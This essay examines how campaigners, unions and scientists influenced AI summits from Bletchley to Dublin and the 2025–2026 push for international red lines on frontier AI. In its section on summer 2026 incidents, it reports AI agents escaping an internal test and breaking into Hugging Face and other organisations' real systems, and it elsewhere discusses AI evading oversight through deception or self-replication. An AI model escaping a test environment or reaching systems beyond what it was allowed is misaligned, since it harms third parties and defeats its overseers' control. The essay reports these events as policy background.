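South Korea and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, widened the agenda from safety to include innovation and inclusivity. Ministers used "inclusivity" mainly to mean that poorer countries and vulnerable groups should share in the benefits of AI. They offered workers retraining and mentioned protecting employees' rights, which was far less than the place in decision-making that the TUC had asked for. The wider agenda is poor evidence that the protesters had persuaded anyone, because developing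 countries had their own reasons to want a share of the benefits and South Korea had an industry to promote.

The language on loss of control became more specific in Seoul. Ministers recognised that a model might evade human oversight through "manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" in a 2023 report on testing whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. Within a year, an independent research group's term had entered an agreement between governments, which Betsill and Corell count as a sign of influence. The group probably achieved this through inside advocacy, since it was already advising the British taskforce. The companies were also using the idea in their own safety policies by then, so they may have brought it to ministers too.

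Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies made voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on the first day in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The law firm Freshfields notes that the companies were to publish details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France. The commitments were the closest either summit came to the pause proposed in the March letter. But each company sets its own threshold and decides when it has crossed it, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. Bengio welcomed the commitments in Tech Monitor and said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

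Governments promised to work on thresholds with companies, civil society and academia, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. This gave civil society a stated role in later work, which counts as a procedural gain under Betsill and Corell's scheme, but ministers did not specify who would take part or how much weight their views would have.

### Did the frontier crowd out present harms?

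Critics of the summit argued that ministers have limited time and that every hour spent on hypothetical superintelligence delays rules for systems already in use. The Bletchley Declaration gives this argument some support, because governments called present harms urgent but the plan of work at the end concerns only frontier risk. Sunak also used uncertainty about advanced AI as a reason to delay legislation. In a speech on 26 October, quoted by Computer Weekly, he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet fully understand. That reasoning does not apply to automated dismissal or biased loan decisions, which regulators understood well enough to act on.

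Defenders of the agenda replied that governments could address both frontier risks and present harms. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, argued that nobody should wait until just before human-level AI arrives to discuss its risks. The chair's summary likewise records that addressing frontier risks "is not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing ones. Events outside Britain partly support this. Joe Biden signed an executive order covering bias, workers and competition two days before the summit, and EU negotiators agreed on their AI law about five weeks after it. In Britain, the government had already chosen light regulation in its white paper, months before Sunak announced the summit, so it did not drop a planned law to focus on frontier risks. The summit clearly took attention and seats from groups concerned with present harms, but there is little sign that it kept them from getting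 legislation.

The case for the frontier focus is based on its results. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. According to TIME, the British institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three of the most advanced before their release. Previously, only the companies had been able to run such tests. Britain also commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science, which the other countries at Bletchley agreed to support. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit. Academics wrote it with advice from experts whom governments nominated, whereas Qureshi had feared a body in which companies graded themselves.

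It is less certain that the institute has made AI safer. TIME reported that it often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. In 2023 British officials asked the companies for model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but dropped the request when the companies refused. The officials concluded that they could not risk antagonising firms whose cooperation they needed. This supports Kak's objection that voluntary testing leaves the companies in charge. The institute has still outlasted the government that founded it, and is now called the AI Security Institute.

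The letters do not fully account for these institutions. Sunak's government created the taskforce before the extinction statement, and it might have tested models for cyber and biological dangers on national security grounds alone. But the campaigners still had at least moderate influence on Betsill and Corell's scheme, because they helped set the summit's agenda and framing, and high influence if one counts the scientists and researchers who moved into official roles. The groups concerned with present harms had low to moderate influence. They secured a few invitations with Harris's help and may have secured some sentences, but they got none of the binding rules they wanted.

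Despite their quarrel, the signatories of the March letter and of the November communiqué both wanted regulators with real powers, independent scrutiny of models and legal liability for harm. They disagreed about which dangers deserved ministers' time, and many of the protesters also distrusted the other side's wealth and industry connections. That distrust has lasted. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from a group that works on present harms, accepts that long-term risks matter but objects that the schools of thought most concerned with them receive "outsized resources". Because the two movements were mostly arguing with each other in public about extinction, Sunak could disappoint both on regulation with little political risk.

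## AI summits and counter-events from Paris to Dublin, 2025–2026

Critics of the Bletchley Park summit had wanted more participants and a broader agenda. Later hosts partly met both demands, but shifted the main subject from safety to investment. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that about 100 people took part at Bletchley and more than 1,000 in Paris, while New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants. Ireland's summit in Dublin was much smaller and part of a different series, but it shows more precisely what a complaint from outside can achieve.

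| Summit | Participants | Who signed the final text | Place of civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | About 100 | 28 countries and the EU | A few invited guests |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 | 61 signatories | Steering committee and working groups, restricted access to the main summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded | More than 90 countries | Working groups and accredited sessions, no access on the leaders' day |
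| Dublin, October 2026 | About 1,500 expected | European governments, without Italy and Spain | One union speaker |

### Paris: a wider agenda and weaker language on safety

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The previous autumn, the consultation platform Make.org and partners including The Future Society, a policy non-profit, collected answers from more than 11,000 members of the public and about 200 expert organisations. Many respondents wanted firmer rules and independent oversight. Rietig's work on the climate talks suggests this was the right time to reach a government. But the questions followed themes France had already chosen, including work, trust and public-interest AI, so a match between the answers and the agenda does not show that the public changed the agenda.

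France also gave civil society groups places on a steering committee and in working groups. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) call these bodies' impact "variable" and add that access to the main summit was restricted.

Many researchers and campaigners met at fringe events in the days before the Paris summit. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name combines the concerns of the two camps that had quarrelled over Bletchley, held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters. The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium discussed how the public could help shape AI systems, and AI Safety Connect brought together safety researchers and officials. On 10 February, the writer Éric Sadin and the journalist Éric Barbier held a counter-summit at a theatre near the Grand Palais, where the governments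 were meeting. Speakers from journalism, teaching and other occupations described what generative AI was doing to their work. They were mainly addressing the French public, and there is no sign that negotiators adopted their ideas.

The final statement had 61 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India, according to The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI*. US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill" the industry. Britain refused to sign, citing its national interest, and also thought the text did too little about national security.

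Several subjects that campaigners had raised since 2023 appeared in the statement. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, in partnership with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. More than 100 environmental and digital rights groups had asked governments to keep AI's demand for energy and materials within environmental limits, but the energy observatory would only measure energy use.

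They also listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities. At Bletchley, only the British chair's summary had mentioned it, so its inclusion in an agreed text was an advance for critics such as Amba Kak. France had reason enough of its own to want it there, because it hoped European companies would catch up with American ones.

Unions got more from employers than from governments. In the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), companies promised more training and accepted that "social dialogue" (talks with workers' representatives) should be part of introducing AI. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, spoke at the summit and welcomed the pledge. In *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining*, the federation counted it among the summit's significant outcomes but asked companies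 to turn it into "concrete actions", since nothing obliged them to.

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk lost ground in Paris. Ministers at the Seoul summit had hoped to bring proposals on risk thresholds to France, but the Paris statement contains none. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits but only noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the same phrase protesters had used about Bletchley.

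The deadline that companies accepted in Seoul had more effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published safety frameworks within about a week of the Paris summit's opening. This is reasonable evidence that a promise with a deadline changed what companies disclosed, though it does not show any change in how they built their models.

Campaigners probably did not cause the change of agenda and could not have prevented it. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and opposed new regulation, and Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. Those who had objected to Bletchley's narrow focus on frontier risk got their wider agenda, but most of the added attention went to investment, and the groups were no closer to binding rules.

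### New Delhi: mass attendance and a closed day

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country and the first open to people without an invitation. It included a large exhibition, so the attendance figure of 600,000 is a poor guide to how many people discussed policy, let alone influenced it.

India created more official routes for outsiders than earlier hosts had. It set up working groups and expert groups before the summit, accredited preparatory events in several places, and included sessions by civil society organisations in the main programme. But the organisers excluded civil society from the fourth day, when Narendra Modi spoke and heads of state and company executives were present. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out the contradiction on a panel that the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day,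 in a distant room. She also noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, mapped the summit's agenda session by session. Drawing on the researcher Amber Sinha's account of the mapping, Alanoca and Okolo report that it supported a common complaint that the organisers promised to "democratise" AI but left little room to discuss how to redistribute power and value or hold anyone accountable. The mapping is good evidence of what people could debate in public but weaker evidence about the declaration, because officials can negotiate a text without regard to what happens on the panels.

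More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the declaration, which endorsed national sovereignty over AI, wider access to the resources needed to build it, and innovation suited to local needs. Hickok and colleagues think that the growing participation of researchers and civil society across the summits helped bring such themes into the debate. That is plausible, but the themes would probably have appeared anyway, because many governments in poorer countries want cheaper computing power and less dependence on American and Chinese companies regardless of what campaigners say.

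Two other demands were less successful. Hickok and colleagues think governments did not adequately address human rights. Governments also created no mechanism to check whether anyone keeps the voluntary promises made at the summit. The lack of obligations may help explain why the United States signed this text after refusing to sign the one in Paris.

Hickok and colleagues conclude that the host "granted" civil society its place without negotiating the terms, and that the panels and working groups had little connection with the decisions. They describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite campaigners to speak but seldom let them help set the agenda. Their own organisations ran a side event in Delhi for more than 400 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, so they had no obvious reason to play down what such events achieve. This makes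 their assessment more credible.

As the official summits focused less on safety and ethics, the events around them became more regular. Alanoca and Okolo give four examples. Two of them, AI Safety Connect and the symposium on participatory AI, had also been held in Paris the year before. The other two were the side event that Hickok and colleagues' organisations ran and a research colloquium for the global South.

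The summit series has no secretariat, and each host chooses its own themes, so campaigners have to find new contacts and learn new procedures every time. A side event that moves with the summit can preserve some of that knowledge, but it can also become a substitute for access to the summit itself. Nobody has yet shown that such an event changed a summit declaration.

### Geneva: a counter-summit and a place to speak

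Critics of the G7 discussed AI and inequality at a counter-summit in Geneva in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026). The G7 leaders met across the lake in Évian, France. Officials usually draft most of a G7 text in the months before the leaders arrive, so an event held alongside the summit has little chance of altering it, and there is no evidence that this one did. Jubilee 2000, which made a single precise demand, at least drew a written reply from the G8 presidency in 1998.

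Three weeks later, also in Geneva, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave campaigners and academics an official place to speak alongside governments and companies. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, told participants that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, Swissinfo reported. Campaigners had been asking for the same thing, but Rösti had reasons to support it without their persuasion. Switzerland was to host the next summit, and Geneva earns much of its income from international meetings.

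The UN General Assembly designed the Dialogue for discussion. Governments do not negotiate binding commitments there, and the co-chairs summarise what participants have said. A campaigner's point can therefore appear in the summary without any government having accepted it, as happened with the chair's summary at Bletchley. Nobody has yet shown that a civil society speaker altered one of the Dialogue's conclusions. Showing this would require successive drafts of the summary or testimony from the people who wrote it, and would still not show that states had promised anything.

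### Dublin: ten minutes for the unions

Ireland held its International AI Summit on 14 October 2026, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The summit opened a "European AI Innovation Month" that ended in Brussels in November, according to the Irish Presidency's *International AI Summit*. The event's website, the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit*, carried the slogan "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness" and listed attendance as invitation-only.

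Companies and business groups held 37 of the 45 speaking slots (82 per cent) at Ireland's AI summit, according to Carolan's count in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (2026). The other eight went to three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister, three other ministers and one trade unionist. The unionist was the only civil society speaker on the agenda, which listed no academics. The speakers on the health care panel all came from four companies, and none represented patients or a health authority.

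The balance mattered because Ireland was also chairing the last stage of negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that critics regard as deregulation, and European officials were expected at the summit. Ireland also depends heavily on American technology companies. Microsoft and Apple alone had paid about 40 per cent of its corporate tax the year before. Executives would probably have had good access to Irish ministers without a summit, but the event gave them a public platform and a day in the same building as European commissioners.

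### How the union speaker got onto the agenda

Irish unions complained publicly in July that the summit had no place for workers, even on its planned panel about AI in the workplace. In September the Financial Services Union, which represents bank staff, repeated the criticism. It then lobbied the government and met Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI. A few weeks before the summit, members of parliament challenged the minister in charge of it at a committee hearing. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) reports that the organisers added a union speaker after that hearing.

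The speaker came from the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) and shared a ten-minute slot with Technology Ireland, an employers' group. The Financial Services Union (FSU) also got a place as a delegate without a speaking role. Its general secretary, John O'Connell, complained in the union's *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026) that unions "should not have to lobby Government to receive an invite".

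This is stronger evidence of influence than most campaigns have. The unions made a specific demand, the government had planned to go ahead without them, and the change followed pressure from both unions and parliament. Without that pressure, very probably no union would have spoken. The committee hearing seems to have mattered most. Dutch campaigners similarly used their parliament to send a reluctant government to the nuclear ban talks. But the concession was tiny. If the two speakers divided their time equally, the CWU had five minutes at a one-day event.

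### What the Workers' AI Counter Summit did

The CWU, which was due to speak at the summit, was also organising an event against it. Its branch for technology workers, the Digital and Techworker Alliance (DATA), held the Workers' AI Counter Summit at the union's headquarters on 10 and 11 October. DATA Ireland's *AI Counter Summit* (2026) explains that the slogan, "Workers Against Slopaganda", was aimed at companies introducing AI for profit regardless of its effects, not at all technology. The organisers wanted to discuss collective bargaining and the democratic control of AI. One of them, John Bohan, told Carolan that public debate was "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests".

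The programme covered workplaces and wider politics. Abeba Birhane, who directs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, was to speak about the workers who prepare data for AI systems. She had previously been in a dispute with the UN's AI for Good summit over an earlier talk. Sonia Fereidooni, a doctoral student and union member, was to discuss efforts to unionise Google DeepMind. The programme also included the writer Paris Marx, who had a forthcoming book on data centres. Another panel covered fundamental rights, and groups including Oxfam, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and the Dutch research group SOMO were due to take part.

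The counter-summit drew media coverage. Participants heard that employers were using AI to monitor staff who gained nothing from it, and that parts of the legal profession were moving to eliminate many entry-level jobs, according to The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff* (2026). American public radio also covered the event in Rubin's *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI* (2026).

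Any further effect is hard to find. The union speaker was on the official agenda by 9 October, the day before the counter-summit opened, so the event itself cannot have secured the speaker's place. Preparations for it may have helped a little, because DATA had been inviting contributions since the summer and the government could expect some bad publicity.

The counter-summit probably did not affect the Dublin Declaration either. Ministers launched the declaration three days after the counter-summit closed, and governments normally settle such a text more than three days before its launch. In it, they promised to "reduce critical dependencies" on others for AI. Marie Boran pointed out in TechCentral.ie's *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* (2026) that they never defined sovereignty or named the countries on which Europe depends. Smyth signed the declaration for Ireland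 and then introduced the morning's keynote speaker, the president of Microsoft.

The most plausible later effect of the unions' event is a new forum on AI's consequences for work. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, announced it on the day of the summit and urged critics to focus on the positive side of the technology, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). The forum deals with the unions' main subject, and the announcement came three days after their event. However, governments seldom create a forum that quickly. Unions had also been pressing ministers since July, members of parliament had taken up their complaint, and a large public sector strike closed the country's schools on the day of the announcement. Records showing when and why officials first proposed the forum could settle the question. For now, the evidence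 supports only the claim that the unions' campaign as a whole may have contributed.

The unions had other ways to reach politicians. As of 13 October, the Financial Services Union was due to appear before the Irish parliament's AI committee the following week. Owen Reidy, the general secretary of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions, was also preparing to tell politicians that workers should have a central role as workplaces change. The congress planned to warn them that "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine attempts to improve job quality, according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026). A parliamentary hearing gives a union more time to make its case than it had at the summit, and legislators can question ministers afterwards.

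The unions had at most moderate influence on the summit by Betsill and Corell's indicators, since they changed one agenda item and, as far as is known, nothing in the declaration. The counter-summit's separate contribution is too small to detect.

### Who raised safety in Dublin

Independent groups concerned with catastrophic risk had no speaker at the Dublin summit, a trade event whose organisers wanted to talk about growth, but recent incidents kept safety on the agenda. A co-founder of Google DeepMind described these incidents as "early warning shots" of AI's potential for harm, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that hacking and so-called rogue AI were undermining public trust.

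EU leaders held a separate meeting on AI in Dublin in November, where they heard from Geoffrey Hinton and from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral (Stanciuc 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). Hinton spoke directly to heads of government, which the counter-summit's speakers had not done. He was probably invited more because of his scientific reputation than because of any campaign. Just before the Dublin meeting, governments issued a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris, outside the summit series (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

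### What Switzerland has promised for June 2027

Swiss officials have so far made more promises about who should be heard in Geneva than about what governments should agree there. On 6 May 2026, the Federal Office of Communications joined an online workshop with more than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government. The Global Network Initiative, which co-organised the workshop, reports in *Collective Stewardship* (2026) that the officials wanted to strengthen AI governance, continue the work of earlier summits and avoid duplicating the UN Dialogue. They prioritised including people and companies from poorer regions, and planned to involve international organisations based in Geneva, such as the Red Cross and the International Labour Organization. They had not yet settled the format or scope.

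Participants wanted the summit's commitments to be based on human rights. They asked governments to address present harms, such as biometric surveillance and data centres' water and energy use, alongside longer-term frontier risks. Their most common practical request was for funding and help with visas, because Geneva is expensive and governments often refuse visas to people from the regions the Swiss say they want to hear from.

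A group of North American participants asked whether Switzerland would give civil society a formal role in setting the agenda and disclose how its contributions affected decisions. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, so that campaigners' discussions are no longer separate from officials' decision-making. Alanoca and Okolo also want civil society to help design the programme, and they ask for dates that suit people from different regions.

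The workshop's participants also proposed a public register giving each commitment a named owner and a deadline, along with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. This would make it harder for governments and companies to make a promise at one summit and forget it by the next. It would work best if later hosts maintained it, which nobody can yet guarantee. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the 2028 summit, but Hickok and colleagues noted in March 2026 that this was unconfirmed, and Swiss officials later mentioned that Japan was also interested.

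Switzerland could accept the register and the request for disclosure without other governments' consent, since the host controls how it receives and publishes contributions. If it published what each group asked for and what officials then changed, researchers could trace influence on a summit text without relying on leaks and interviews. The groups also asked early, holding their workshop 13 months before the summit, while its scope was still open.

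## From the red lines campaign to the Paris Call, 2025–2026

Groups that warn of catastrophic risk had little success at the AI summits after Seoul. In September 2025 some of them went to the UN to ask governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their campaign is the most direct test yet of what such groups can achieve, because it set a deadline, as Jubilee 2000 did. By November 2026 two sets of governments had issued statements about controlling frontier AI. Neither statement prohibits anything, and the heads of AI companies influenced the first more visibly than the campaigners did.

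### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the campaign on 22 September 2025 at the meeting that marked the UN's 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, 2025) arranged to present it at a side event at UN headquarters three days later. CeSIA manages the campaign with The Future Society, which helped France consult the public before the Paris summit.

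The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It also lists over 90 organisations, including groups on both sides of the dispute over the Bletchley summit's focus on remote dangers. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models, signed the call, as did Connected by Data, which had coordinated the 2023 letter against that focus.

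The signatories could support the call partly because it did not settle the hardest question, what the red lines should be. It asked only for an agreement on red lines that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers offered examples without endorsing any. Some concern loss of control, such as a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Others concern mass surveillance or chatbots that pose as people. Although signatories did not have to agree on any specific prohibition, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said the call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

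The breadth of the text disappointed some of the people most worried about catastrophe. In the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organisers' post on the online forum LessWrong, one reader regretted that the call did not mention extinction. Another replied that extinction might still be too vague a risk for such a document.

The organisers also proposed a route to an agreement. Governments could endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue could define them more precisely in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or an alliance of willing states would launch them with a joint ministerial statement. In New Delhi, however, governments concentrated on sovereignty and access to computing power. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue.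 According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most groups of respondents ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first.

Days after the campaign's launch, on 24 September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. He was speaking about UN plans in general, but a treaty of the kind the campaign wanted would meet the same objection.

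### A ban on superintelligence and the scientists' dialogues

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a more radical call for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human minds) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities signed at first, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000 soon afterwards.

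In its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute stressed how far apart the signatories were politically. They included Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The release also cited a poll in which Americans opposed superintelligence.

Such a coalition may help persuade voters and legislators. But the statement named no forum, deadline or official who should act, so its influence on diplomacy is hard to trace. It asked for more than the institute's 2023 letter, which sought only a six-month pause. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) contrasted the petition with Trump's enthusiasm for AI.

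Senior scientists had meanwhile been working more quietly. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought Chinese and Western researchers together in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Beijing in 2024, participants recommended red lines, including one against AI that can replicate or improve itself without human approval. The 2025 campaign cites their statement as a precedent. In Venice later in 2024, participants proposed an international body to help states adopt common safety measures, including "tripwires", or warning signs that would require a response.

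Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. Evangelista's archival research supports a more modest claim, which he could make only because Soviet records and memoirs had become available. Researchers may wait just as long for comparable Chinese records. Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, took part in the dialogues and signed the red lines call, but China signed neither of the two government statements of 2026.

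### Incidents and warnings in the summer of 2026

Several security incidents made the subject urgent. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases of its models reaching other organisations' real systems during tests. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats these disclosures as the background to the UN's interest that autumn.

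On 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint appeal. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. The appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. Some news reports, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described it as a demand to slow development, which is a stronger demand than the appeal makes.

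The appeal's signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist. The appeal falls outside civil society as defined here because company managers and staff signed it, although a few of them, including Pachocki, had also supported the red lines call.

The main events of September followed quickly.

| September 2026 | Event |
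|---|---|
| Week of the 7th | Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, publicly puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent |
| 12th | More than 70 British parliamentarians are pressing the prime minister to support safeguards on superintelligence |
| 15th | Britain's deputy leader says the government must "heed the warnings" |
| 16th | Norway's prime minister says he is consulting foreign colleagues; PauseAI protests outside Downing Street |
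| 21st | Norway and Finland publish the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| 23rd | The UN Security Council meets to discuss AI safety |
| 29th | Companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |

By the middle of the month, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had issued public warnings. Amodei and Altman had called for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

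### PauseAI at Downing Street

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people joined the campaign in the days before its supporters gathered at Downing Street on 16 September 2026. Joseph Miller, the group's British director, attributed this to news of what AI researchers themselves believed, saying, "Suddenly the message clicks." IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) also linked the protest to Hubinger's warning.

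Miller's account suggests that warnings from inside the industry brought people to the campaign, whatever the campaign had done earlier to spread the idea. There is little sign that the protest influenced ministers. Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, had told a trade union congress the day before the protest that there were "clearly huge risks" without proper safeguards. She wanted the government to heed warnings from people "at the forefront" of developing the technology.

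The parliamentarians had a better chance of influencing her, since they were already pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, by 12 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI After Anthropic Insider* (2026). But Hubinger's warning came at about the same time, so we cannot tell their effect from his by the dates.

Later protests drew more people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November and that hundreds joined a march on 5 December organised by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and the campaign Pull The Plug UK. Both events came after the government statements discussed below.

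### The Nordic Call and its three requests

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

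The Call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

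The first two requests were familiar by 2026. The Future of Life Institute had called for independent audits in its 2023 letter, and ministers in Seoul had promised to promote external evaluations. The third was closer to what campaigners had proposed. The red lines organisers had suggested an impartial body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify compliance with an agreement, and the scientists in Venice had wanted an international body and tripwires.

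Under the campaign's plan, states would prohibit certain capabilities or uses, whereas under the Nordic plan, a new capability would lead to a meeting. The Call does not specify what states should do at that meeting.

In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had also proposed something like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain capability threshold. The Nordic drafters could have taken the idea from scientists, campaigners, a company, or UN officials who had discussed it since.

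The Nordic Call's wording is closest to that of the AI employees' appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*. The appeal begins a sentence with "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" and says that all three might need a way to gain time. The Nordic Call says "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now." Both texts then mention addressing risks and strengthening oversight. Coincidence is unlikely, so the Nordic Call's drafters probably drew on the appeal, unless both texts borrowed from a third.

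If the drafters did borrow from the appeal, they left out its main point, the option to slow down. Stubb's comments at the launch fit this reading. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports him saying that the world can compete, cooperate or slow development, and that he considers cooperation the best way forward. Støre came a little closer to the employees' position, saying that development should proceed at a pace that lets people keep control.

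### What moved Norway's prime minister

Five days before the launch, Støre had explained his reasons in *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB. He found it very thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own businesses. He argued that governments would have intervened if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. He was therefore in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response.

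The report appeared early on 16 September, almost certainly before PauseAI's supporters had gathered in London, so their protest is very unlikely to have prompted Støre's calls. NTB also mentioned Hubinger and the employees' appeal, but Støre himself stressed the company heads.

The Call supports the politician's explanation, because it refers first to recent incidents and then to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". But a politician may prefer to cite powerful executives even when campaigners have also influenced him, and the "scientists" could include Bengio and Hinton, who had signed both 2025 campaign texts.

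Støre also had experience of this kind of diplomacy. As foreign minister, he had announced the first of the conferences that led to the nuclear ban treaty, so he already knew from experience, rather than from campaigners, that smaller states could start without the largest ones.

The red lines organisers had contact with some of the governments that signed. They report engaging diplomats from more than 20 countries and holding six workshops in six months, and they name participants from the EU, Canada, Denmark and Singapore, among others. The published list does not include Norway or Finland, but it covers only some of the countries the organisers say they engaged. Officials from several signatories had therefore probably heard the campaign's arguments before September, but this does not show that the campaign helped write the draft.

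The organisers' account also needs some caution, because it counts US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with his attack on regulation in Paris in 2025.

Researchers could settle much of this from documents. Norwegian ministries keep public registers of their correspondence, which could be checked for letters from campaigners to Støre's office before 21 September. An early draft that credited the red lines campaign, or a covering note from one of its organisers, would be much better evidence than any similarity between the final texts.

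Critics in Norway thought the Call would change little. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, as saying that the Call had no real power and that Støre's signature does not govern what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor, said it contained no treaty, obligation or sanction, only a promise to want rules. Asked on the radio what an appeal could change, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, called the question fair but said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic means they had.

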